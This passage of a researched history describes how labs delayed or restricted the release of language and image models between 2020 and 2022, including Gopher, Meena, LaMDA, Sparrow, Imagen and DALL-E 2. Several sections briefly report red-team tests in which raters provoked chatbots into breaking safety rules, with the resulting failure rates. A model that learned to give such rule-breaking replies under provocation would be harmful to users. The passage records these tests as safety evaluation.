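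Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the 124 tasks that had published scores for comparison. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher's advantage was clearest in specialised science and humanities subjects, and that it was only about level with other very large models in logic and mathematics. Gopher's documentation lists DeepMind's researchers as the intended users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly."

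DeepMind was less clear about the year's gap. In *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced Gopher alongside a paper that sorts 21 risks of language models into six areas. They promised that DeepMind would "remain cautious and thoughtful", but did not say when it had trained the model.

The best outside evidence on the delay comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that the researcher Ben Cottier carried out for Rethink Priorities in 2022. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher team, told Cottier that DeepMind had withheld the weights, code and data to reduce the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier guessed that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason, and estimated that it could have published nine months sooner. Some of that time must have gone on ordinary work,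 since the team tested Gopher on 152 tasks and studied its biases, but nobody outside DeepMind can say how much.

DeepMind held back the release of its models, but there is no sign that it also held back their development. On the day it announced Gopher, it also announced RETRO, a design that used Gopher's training text and looks up relevant passages while it writes. RETRO matched ordinary models that had about ten times as many weights. In March 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training computation.

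The silence also misled outsiders about who was ahead. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (December 2021), called Gopher DeepMind's "response to GPT-3" and wrote that the lab was joining a group that already included Microsoft, Huawei and the Chinese company Inspur. By Cottier's dates, DeepMind had finished Gopher about seven months before Microsoft and Inspur finished their models. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was about 18 months by publication date, but about 14 months by Cottier's estimates of when each lab finished training.

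### Who caught up with GPT-3, and when

Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted the next token, used all its weights for every token and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about three times as many. By September 2022 he had found twelve such models besides GPT-3. The table gives his estimates for ten of them, leaving out Chinchilla and a Google model that he judged weaker than GPT-3.

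| Model | Developer | Training finished | Months after GPT-3's paper | Cottier's comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 12 | Plausibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | 14 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | July 2021 | 14 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
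| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | September 2021 | 16 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 26 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and partners | August 2022 | 27 | Probably better |

Cottier's headline figures are 7 months for a better model (Gopher) and 23 months for a successful replication (OPT-175B). These overstate the difference, because he timed Gopher to the end of training and OPT-175B to publication. The figures are 7 and 20 months if both are measured to the end of training, or 18 and 23 months if both are measured to publication.

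Only Meta's team was trying to reproduce GPT-3. Most of the others wanted something bigger or different, such as a model for another language, and would have had little reason to make an exact copy. The dates of their models are still good evidence of who had the ability to make one.

All of the models came from well-funded companies, or from partnerships that included one. Cottier was 85% confident that no university group, volunteer collective or very small company had built one alone. Money mostly explains the contrast with 2019, when two master's students copied GPT-2.

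### What slowed the imitators

Computing was the largest obstacle. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million. His estimates for OPT-175B were lower, at $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total, largely because Meta had newer chips. Across these projects, he thought computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

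The next obstacle was engineering skill. Splitting one model across hundreds or thousands of chips is specialised work that few people had done. Skill and money could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing. A budget of about $10 million would have let a team of four, with two years of relevant experience between them, make more mistakes.

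OpenAI's secrecy about details mattered less. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that Connor Leahy co-founded, set out to replicate GPT-3, but the model it released in February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B, was much smaller and weaker. Cottier estimated that the project was delayed two months because there was no public training code, and another four weeks because there was no suitable dataset. He estimated that missing code delayed Meta by only two weeks. OpenAI had published the settings it used to train GPT-3, and EleutherAI copied them instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thought saved it about a month.

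### What sped them up

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but in his view they had not known how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models would improve as they were made larger.

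OpenAI had tried to limit publicity by writing the GPT-3 paper in a way meant to avoid hype and publishing it without the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020, six weeks after the paper. They peaked later that month, when early users of the API posted demonstrations on Twitter, including some of GPT-3 writing working code. OpenAI had chosen the API partly to control misuse, but customers' demonstrations also showed competitors what the model could do far more vividly than the paper had.

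Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward both Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly a few conversations. Irving told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, did not think GPT-3 had surprised researchers in the field, though she found the engineering impressive. Cottier warned that many of his conclusions rest on a small set of cases and on intuition.

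### Open weights from Meta and BigScience

For almost two years after GPT-3's paper, no developer of a comparable model made its weights widely available. Meta changed this in May 2022, when it published smaller versions of OPT for download and offered the largest, with 175 billion weights, to researchers who applied. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. Meta's paper, *OPT* (2022), describes models behind an API as "difficult to study" because researchers cannot get the weights. Meta reported that training the largest model produced a seventh of the carbon emissions of training GPT-3.

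It is doubtful that OPT-175B matched GPT-3. Cottier had counted it as equal because its accuracy averaged only about 2% lower across 14 tests. Readers replied that people who had used both models found OPT much worse. Cottier agreed that if he were starting again, he would probably not call it a successful replication.

BLOOM followed in July 2022. It came from BigScience, an open collaboration started by the company Hugging Face that included academic and independent researchers. French research agencies supplied about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Anyone could download BLOOM, and BigScience presented it as a way to widen full access to such models, which only a few industrial labs had. Like Leahy's first attempt to copy GPT-2, these projects were partly a reaction to labs withholding their models.

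Even so, open models trailed. On 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Cottier was 90% confident that the public still could not freely download any model clearly better than GPT-3. GLM-130B came closest, but its developers required users to apply for access.

### Did keeping the weights delay anyone?

The case that it did rests on those two years. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in May 2020, universities and small companies could have run and altered the model at once. They could not afford to train their own, and only a few would have the money to try even when chips became cheaper. Withholding worked better for GPT-3 than for GPT-2 because the high cost of training kept most organizations from building a copy instead. Cottier likewise attributes the slow spread of these models to the combination of expensive computing and unpublished weights.

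Withholding model weights also kept some kinds of misuse expensive. Cottier estimated that somebody with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of rented computing, compared with about $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Using BLOOM this way would require a good programmer and perhaps three months of preparation, but nobody would review the use, and there would be no account for OpenAI to close.

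The opposing argument is that OpenAI's rivals did not need GPT-3's weights. DeepMind had a better model within seven months of the paper, and Google had one within about eighteen. Cottier doubted that open weights would have helped either lab much, since a lab that wants to train a larger model needs chips, engineers and a reason to spend the money. The GPT-3 paper and demonstrations by OpenAI's customers gave labs that reason. Howard's argument about the value of showing what is possible applies better to GPT-3 than to GPT-2, because it cost much more for a lab to find out for itself.

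Withholding the weights delayed people who wanted to use or study a model like GPT-3, in some cases by two years or more. It probably did little to delay the few labs that could build the next one. The paper mattered more to those labs than the weights did. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had kept its main findings secret, another developer would have reached them in about six months, with a range of one to eighteen months.

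OpenAI did hold back the paper for a while. Cottier thought that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 around October 2019 and could have published about four months earlier than it did. A senior employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the paper partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards AGI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The employee also recalled that the wait had been tense because a rival might have published first. Delaying a paper may slow competitors more than withholding the weights does, but the lab risks losing the credit for its discovery and has nothing to sell in the meantime.

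## Google's unreleased chatbots, Meena and LaMDA

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but sold access to the model. Google was more closed with the two chatbots it built between 2020 and 2022, Meena and then LaMDA. It published detailed papers on how they worked, but for most of that time nobody outside the company could talk to either. Google had trained both for conversation, so they were closer to ChatGPT than GPT-3 was. People who worked at Google disagree about whether it held the chatbots back out of caution, fear of embarrassment or concern for its search business.

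### From side project to Meena

The fullest history of the project, Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, is a reprint of a 2023 Wall Street Journal article. It traces Meena to Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who started a side project around 2018 to build a chatbot that could imitate human conversation better than any before it. Google kept the work private until January 2020, when it published a paper.

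*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a model with 2.6 billion weights, 1.7 times as many as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. Google trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Each training example was a message with up to seven earlier messages from the same thread. To reply to a user, Meena generated 20 candidate answers and chose the one it gave the highest probability.

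The team had people judge every reply in about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots. The raters first decided whether a reply made sense, then whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it is not specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The second question is needed because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for making sense. The average of the two percentages was 86% for people, 79% for Meena and 56% each for Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two established chatbots.

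Adiwardana and colleagues also compared versions of Meena and found that the better a version predicted its test text, the higher people scored its conversation (R² = 0.93). This very strong correlation suggested that Google could get a better chatbot by improving the same kind of model, without designing conversations by hand, and anyone who read the paper could draw the same conclusion.

The scores somewhat overstate Meena's ability. The conversations lasted only 14 to 28 turns, and the tests seldom required knowledge. In about a third of chats with the basic version, Meena began repeating itself towards the end, and it told one user five times that it would love to go to Japan. The team mostly fixed this with a rule that removed repetitive replies.

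Google published sample conversations but no model and no demo. Its blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) attributed this to the difficulty of making the model safe and unbiased. The post added that Google might release the model "in the coming months" to help other researchers, but it never did. VentureBeat noted that nobody could build on the work without the model, and guessed that Google did not want a demo on any site carrying its brand. MIT Technology Review thought the delay was "probably a good thing", and recalled that Microsoft's chatbot Tay had posted racist messages within hours of its launch in 2016.

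Outsiders could not tell how unsafe Meena was. Its developers had measured only whether its replies made sense and were specific, and they had filtered out potentially toxic replies before publishing the conversations.

### How LaMDA worked and how people rated it

The team then gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined the project. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed LaMDA at the company's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. According to the Journal, researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

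Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues published the technical details in *LaMDA* in January 2022. The largest version of the model had 137 billion weights, about 50 times as many as Meena. They trained it for almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's AI chips, using 1.56 trillion words, half of which came from conversations on public forums.

Google then fine-tuned LaMDA on judgements from paid raters. The raters held 6,400 conversations with it to collect data on quality and another 8,000 for safety. In some of the safety conversations, they tried to provoke it into breaking Google's rules. LaMDA learned from these ratings to predict how people would judge a reply. When a user wrote something, it drafted several replies, discarded any it predicted people would find unsafe, and ranked the rest. Making sense counted three times as much in the ranking as being specific or interesting.

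In a further step, LaMDA checked the facts in its drafts. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. The dates do not fit, according to Thoppilan and colleagues, because Miró's career had ended before Gascoigne had a solo show. LaMDA then searched for the two names. The search returned nothing to support the claim, so LaMDA replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement and linked to a source.

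The table gives the scores of the largest model.

| Measure | What raters judged | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Whether the reply makes sense in context | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | Whether it fits this conversation in particular | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | Whether it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity | 15.8% | 25.7% |
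| Safety | Whether it avoids breaking any of the safety rules | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Groundedness | Among replies with factual claims, the share that known sources support | 57.9% | 73.2% |

LaMDA's replies were more interesting than those of workers Google paid to answer the same messages, although Thoppilan and colleagues warn that these workers had little incentive to be witty. LaMDA still did far worse on safety and groundedness than people who could look things up.

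LaMDA gave unsafe replies to about 70 of the 1,458 provocative messages in its safety test. Ordinary users would provoke it less often, but Google's products have very large audiences. At the same failure rate, a million provocative messages would produce about 48,000 unsafe replies. More than a quarter of LaMDA's replies with factual claims had no support from a known source, even though it could use a search tool. In one sample conversation, it correctly denied that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then falsely said he had brought back moon rocks.

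Making the model larger did little to raise its safety score. Before fine-tuning, the smallest version, with 2 billion weights, scored 84.8% and the largest scored 88%. Fine-tuning on human ratings raised the smallest version's score to 93.8%, so safety depended mostly on those ratings. Fine-tuning the largest model took only 36 hours on 64 chips, less than 0.2% of the chip time Google had spent on the original training.

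Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA a recipe from which Google might eventually make "production-ready versions for specific applications".

### Five proposals to let outsiders in

While Google was publishing these results, De Freitas and Shazeer pressed it to let other people use the chatbot. The Journal's article describes five proposals. The last column of the table shows who told the Journal about each.

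| Proposal | Date | Outcome | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside researchers | Before the pair left in 2021 | Executives resisted | Unnamed people who knew of the discussions |
| A limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 | 2020 | Leaders refused, citing the company's AI principles | Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020 |
| Use in Google Assistant, the company's voice helper | From 2020 | The Assistant team ran experiments | Unnamed people familiar with the work |
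| A public demo | Before the pair left in 2021 | Executives held back | Unnamed people familiar with the work |
| Release of a version at the May 2022 conference | 2022 | Google decided against it | Blake Lemoine, a former engineer |

Only two of the five accounts have a named witness, and Google had fired one of those witnesses. But the company did not dispute the general picture. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. He added that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day.

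Lemoine's account needs some qualification, because Google did give outsiders limited access to LaMDA in 2022. At the May conference it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app in which people who signed up could try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks, such as a conversation meant to stay on the subject of dogs. The first outside users got access that August. The demo was very cautious, since Google chose both the users and the subjects. Lemoine may have meant that the company had considered a broader release.

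Lemoine says Google changed its mind because of his claims about LaMDA. He had concluded after long conversations with the chatbot that it was sentient, and he says this was already causing controversy inside the company before the conference. He later published some of the conversations, and Google fired him. The company said his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data-security policies.

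Months before a Google engineer became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that somebody could use this to deceive or manipulate them. The engineer's belief gave executives a new reason to worry about the public's reaction, but it also suggested how absorbing the product could be.

### The company's principles and the memory of Tay

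Google said it refused the limited release because of its AI principles. Pichai had announced the seven principles in 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a military drone project. One requires that AI tools be "built and tested for safety". The LaMDA results partly support Google's explanation, because the team derived its safety measure from these principles and the chatbot did much worse than people on it. But the principles set no passing score, so executives still had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and the principles don't explain why they chose such a strict standard.

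Nemade was blunter in October 2023, when he named public relations and the memory of Tay as the main obstacles to a release, according to Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. "PR always top of mind for leaders", he said. He thought OpenAI did not care much about bad publicity and would release something reasonable, then work with users on the problems. He was convinced that Google would not have released its chatbot without pressure from OpenAI.

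This is compatible with what Nemade told the Journal. A chatbot that praises Hitler, as Tay did, breaks a safety principle and also brings bad press, so managers can cite the principle sincerely and still care most about the press. Fear of another Tay also fits the dates better than most other explanations, since Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016, before any of the proposals, and some Google employees were already worrying about it while Meena was a secret. But Nemade has first-hand knowledge of the project only up to 2020, so he is a better witness to the early refusals than to the later ones.

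Disputes among Google's staff can explain only part of the delay. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. The Journal's sources thought episodes like this made executives more wary of public demos. But Google had declined to release a demo of Meena almost a year before the dispute, and Pichai presented LaMDA on stage about six months after it. Lemoine's claims came even later and could have affected only the last of the five decisions.

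### The search business

Current and former employees told the Journal that executives also worried a public AI demo could hurt Google's search advertising business and its reputation. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. A chatbot that answers in a single paragraph gives people fewer reasons to visit other websites, so it could also worsen Google's long-running dispute with publishers.

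Thibault Sottiaux made a more direct claim in August 2026. He had spent six years at DeepMind and by then led engineering for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. He wrote on X that DeepMind had built a product similar to ChatGPT about a year before ChatGPT launched. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his post in *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), which says that DeepMind first called the chatbot LMChat and later gave it another internal name. According to Sottiaux, Google shelved it for fear that it would compete with Google Search, and did not allow DeepMind to launch anything that might disrupt Google's existing business.

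If there was such a rule, better safety scores would not have been enough to get a DeepMind chatbot released. Sottiaux was in a position to know, but he made the claim almost five years after the event, while working for his former employer's main rival. His claim agrees with what the Journal's unnamed sources said about search, but a document or a second named witness from DeepMind would make it more convincing.

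Jeff Dean, who led Google's research during those years, describes the role of search differently. He told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that employees working from home in the pandemic enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. But the company judged chatbots as it would a search engine, which should be right nearly all the time. By that standard they made too many mistakes, and they also sometimes said offensive things. Dean said Google did not fully appreciate how useful they could be for tasks that nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text.

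Dean attributes the decision to a misjudgement of the chatbot's usefulness, while Sottiaux says Google was defending its revenue. Executives could have believed both that the chatbot was a poor search engine and that it might draw people away from Google Search. A wrong answer under Google's name could also damage trust in Search, even if nobody switched to the chatbot.

Some people at Google saw other uses early on. Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA as a teacher of facts about Mount Everest and as a music adviser, and raters found 65% of its messages helpful in the first role and 57% in the second. Nemade's team had considered video game characters and a bot that would phone people to get them out of awkward situations. So the failure of imagination Dean describes was probably greater among the people who approved launches than among those who built the chatbot.

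### Pichai's account in 2026

Pichai gave his own explanation in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that with LaMDA, Google had conceived the same product as ChatGPT and had been working out how to release it. But he said that in May 2022 Google had no version that had fully gone through RLHF. The version he had seen was "a lot more toxic", and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He also thought that a company used to measuring search quality had a higher standard for launching products.

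The technical part of this matches the LaMDA paper. Google's researchers used ratings to filter and rank replies and to select good conversations for LaMDA to imitate, but did not use reinforcement learning. It is harder to check how toxic the chatbot was, because Pichai did not say which version he tried. In the published test, 12% of replies were unsafe before fine-tuning and about 5% after.

Still, the lack of an RLHF version explains why LaMDA was not ready in May 2022, but not why Google had not made one. Google had the chips, the engineers and thousands of rated conversations, and the method was cheap by its standards. OpenAI had done the equivalent work on GPT-3 with 40 contractors. If Google had been in a hurry to launch, it would probably have given the job priority, as OpenAI did.

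Other evidence also suggests that Google was not close to a launch. When De Freitas and Shazeer were preparing to leave in 2021, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but according to the Journal's sources he did not promise to release it. That would have been an obvious promise to make, since they were leaving because they could not launch their product. In Pichai's favour, AI Test Kitchen was a real step towards release, and Google announced it six months before ChatGPT. The head of search products, Elizabeth Reid, also told the Journal that Google had been demonstrating search with AI-written answers internally since early 2022.

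Nemade and Pichai may both be right about the chatbots they knew. Nemade saw leaders turn down Meena and early LaMDA in 2020, when they could not have known how popular chatbots would become. Pichai was mostly talking about 2022, when the model was better and Google had begun testing it with outsiders. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on LaMDA at Google and later ran Microsoft's AI division. According to ITC.ua, he said everyone at Google could see how well LaMDA worked, but probably half were sceptics who thought it would never be safe.

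Pichai also pointed out that Google had put transformers into Search almost immediately, where they helped interpret queries and web pages and produced some of Search's largest gains in quality. So Google used language models inside a product that already made money, where users never saw text the models had written, but held back the chatbots that would converse with people under Google's name.

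This selective caution looks more like protection of a reputation and a business than like fear of misuse. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it worried about what spammers and propagandists would do with the model, whereas Google's executives, in most of these accounts, worried about what the chatbot itself would say to ordinary users. None of the witnesses mentions a wish to avoid starting a race. Google's later conduct is consistent with this reading. In early 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular, Google told the Journal that it wanted testers to have its own chatbot, Bard, even if Bard was not perfect.

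The safety concerns had a basis, because LaMDA did produce unsafe and invented replies, and a company with Google's audience had good reason to be stricter than a start-up. But a competitor's success would not have made those replies safer.

### Sparrow, DeepMind's other chatbot

DeepMind then worked separately from the Google researchers who built LaMDA. In September 2022 it published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot based on its Chinchilla model. DeepMind had used RLHF to train Sparrow to follow a list of rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human, and to support factual answers with evidence from Google searches. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind did not open it to the public.

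Sparrow weakens the argument that Google lacked an RLHF chatbot. DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned, had one four months after Google announced AI Test Kitchen and two months before ChatGPT. Sparrow still broke its rules fairly often under pressure, and turning a research system into a service for millions of people takes more work, but RLHF was by then available inside Alphabet.

DeepMind may also have been less interested in products than OpenAI was. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the lab, *The Infinity Machine*, portrays its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as someone who sees himself as a pure scientist. A book review on the forum LessWrong quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer adds that DeepMind underestimated the gains from larger models around 2019 and fell behind for a while.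 A lab with these priorities might leave a chatbot unreleased even if nobody forbade its release, though Sottiaux's account suggests that somebody did forbid it.

### What Google delayed and whom it lost

Google kept developing its chatbots while it withheld them. LaMDA, whose paper came two years after Meena's, had about fifty times as many weights and was trained on almost forty times as much text. In the same period Google also trained PaLM, an even larger general-purpose model. There is no sign that withholding the chatbots led anyone at Google to train less.

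Google may have delayed public access to a chatbot like LaMDA by up to about eighteen months, the time between Pichai's demonstration of LaMDA and the launch of ChatGPT. The real delay was probably shorter, because the demonstration consisted of two prepared recordings and the chatbot still had serious faults in January 2022. But people used ChatGPT even though it also invented facts when it launched.

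The clearest harm to Google was losing the people who had built the chatbot. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021, telling colleagues they were frustrated that they could not get their work to the public. That November they incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters such as Socrates. In an early 2023 interview quoted by the Journal, Shazeer said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

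The LaMDA paper came out two months after the two men founded Character.AI, and it listed both of them with a note that they had done the work while at Google. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022. Google kept LaMDA's weights, but the men took with them what they had learned by building it, and Google's decision to hold the model back gave them a reason to use that knowledge elsewhere. Suleyman also left, raised about $1.5 billion and launched a chatbot called Pi.

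By then Google had lost much of the advantage it might have had in products, although it remained strong in research. It had also learned from few outside users, relying mainly on paid raters and its own staff. Dean still thinks taking more time was "not a bad path", and when he asked himself whether Google should have released the chatbot earlier, he answered "Maybe". Shazeer returned to Google in 2024 and became one of the leaders of its Gemini models.

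## Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

Google also withheld models that made pictures. Between April and August 2022, three developers announced text-to-image models, which draw whatever a user describes. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers for a small group of testers, then gradually admitted more people. Google published a paper on Imagen but let nobody outside the company use the model. Stability AI, a London start-up, put the weights of Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download. Because the three models did much the same job, they allow an unusually direct comparison of release policies.

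### How Imagen draws a picture

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) describes Imagen as a chain of four networks. The first, a text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. The team used T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion weights that was trained only on text, and left its weights unchanged.

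The other three networks are diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model recover the originals. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the encoded prompt. Imagen's main diffusion model has 2 billion weights and draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two smaller models then add detail as they enlarge it, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

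Imagen also has a way to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

When w is 1, the second term disappears and the prompt has its ordinary influence. When w is 3, Imagen takes three times the first estimate and subtracts twice the second. High values of w used to produce garish, unnatural colours, and Saharia and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling pixel values that had gone out of range.

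DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history. One network predicts CLIP's numerical summary of a suitable picture, and another draws a picture from that summary. The Imagen team found that it could skip the prediction step, and that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion model did. Competitors could learn this from the Imagen paper without having the model's weights.

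### Imagen's results

The usual automatic test for such models was the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. The model generates a picture for each of 30,000 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. An image-recognition network converts each generated picture and each real photograph to a list of numbers, and a formula measures how far the two sets differ in their averages and in how they vary. Lower scores are better. Imagen scored 7.27, compared with 10.39 for DALL-E 2 and 17.89 for OpenAI's first DALL-E, from 2021. The best model trained on COCO itself scored 7.55.

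FID does not fully match people's judgments of quality, so the team also used human raters. When raters saw an Imagen picture beside the real photograph for the same caption, they chose Imagen's as more realistic 39.5% of the time. A score of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. Without pictures of people, the figure rose to 43.9%, which suggests Imagen was worse at drawing people than other subjects.

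The team wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that include misspelt words, exact numbers of objects and unlikely combinations. Raters compared eight pictures from each of two models and clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both realism and matching the prompt. The Decoder's *Imagen* includes an example with the prompt "A panda making latte art". Three of Imagen's four pictures matched the prompt, while all four of DALL-E 2's showed a panda's face in the milk foam.

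Google designed this comparison and chose the prompts. OpenAI researchers had allowed it to use DALL-E 2's pictures, but outsiders could not repeat the test with their own prompts. Visitors to the project's website could only combine preset phrases, such as a raccoon, a cowboy hat and a skateboard.

### Why Google released neither code nor a demo

Google gave two main reasons for withholding Imagen. The first was possible misuse, for which Saharia and colleagues cited harassment and misinformation. The second was the training data. Google had trained Imagen on about 460 million captioned images from its internal collections and another 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset gathered from the web. An outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M. Google's small-scale checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to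 show professions according to Western gender stereotypes. The team concluded that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

These reasons are more specific than the ones Google gave for withholding Meena, but the team published no measurements of the bias and left a proper study for later. Google could also have dropped LAION-400M and retrained Imagen, so the problem with the training data justified a delay better than an indefinite refusal.

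A month later Google announced a second image model, Parti, which works more like a language model. It represents a picture as a sequence of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and predicts them one after another. Its largest version had 20 billion weights and scored an FID of 7.23, slightly better than Imagen's. According to *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), Google again withheld the model, code and data because of bias, unsafe content and the risk of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people.

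The Parti team carefully filtered its main training data, but later added LAION-400M because it improved performance. As a result, Parti sometimes produced sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. A product team would have to fix this problem, but a team that doesn't plan to release its model can accept it. The expectation that nobody outside Google would use Parti may therefore have made it less fit for release. Google was restricting the model's release but not its development.

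### DALL-E 2's growing list of users

DALL-E 2 had many of the same faults, and OpenAI chose to study them with a limited group of users. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and they advised it to start with trusted users only, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI agreed, and at first about 400 people had access, including its own staff and board members. They could not use the pictures commercially. Michigan Public (2022) reported that OpenAI feared disinformation but also worried that its servers would fail if too many people used the model at once, so the waiting list was partly due to limited server capacity.

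| Date (2022) | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Use that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | None yet |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list | Over 3 million pictures in total |
| 20 July | The first of 1 million people invited from the waiting list | None given |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | Over 1.5 million users, over 2 million pictures a day |
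| 3 November | Also developers, through an API | Over 3 million users, over 4 million pictures a day |

The first results were encouraging, but they are weak evidence about what the general public would do. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of the pictures that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and closed the accounts responsible. That comes to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 pictures. OpenAI had chosen many of these users, who knew it was watching, and had asked them not to share realistic faces.

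The preview also helped OpenAI reduce bias. Early users flagged stereotyped pictures, and in July the company changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter" that specify neither race nor gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The change addressed one of the faults Google had cited as a reason for keeping Imagen private.

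OpenAI announced other safeguards in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). The company blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and it had removed the most explicit images from the training data. In the same post, OpenAI set a price of $15 for about 460 images and gave users commercial rights.

At the pace it set in May, OpenAI would have needed about 19 years to admit a million people. Two months later it planned to invite that many within weeks. Better filters may explain part of this change, but OpenAI also had competitors and a product to sell. Miles Brundage told Vox in the spring that some of OpenAI's researchers had been keen to release DALL-E 2 because "they were seeing that others were catching up". OpenAI had warned in its risk document that the preview could lead others to invest more in the technology.

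OpenAI ended the DALL-E 2 waiting list five weeks after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company credited improved safety systems and did not mention Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had sent the July invitations before Stable Diffusion came out, so the release cannot have started the expansion of access, though it may have hastened the end of the waiting list.

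### Stable Diffusion's release and the misuse that followed

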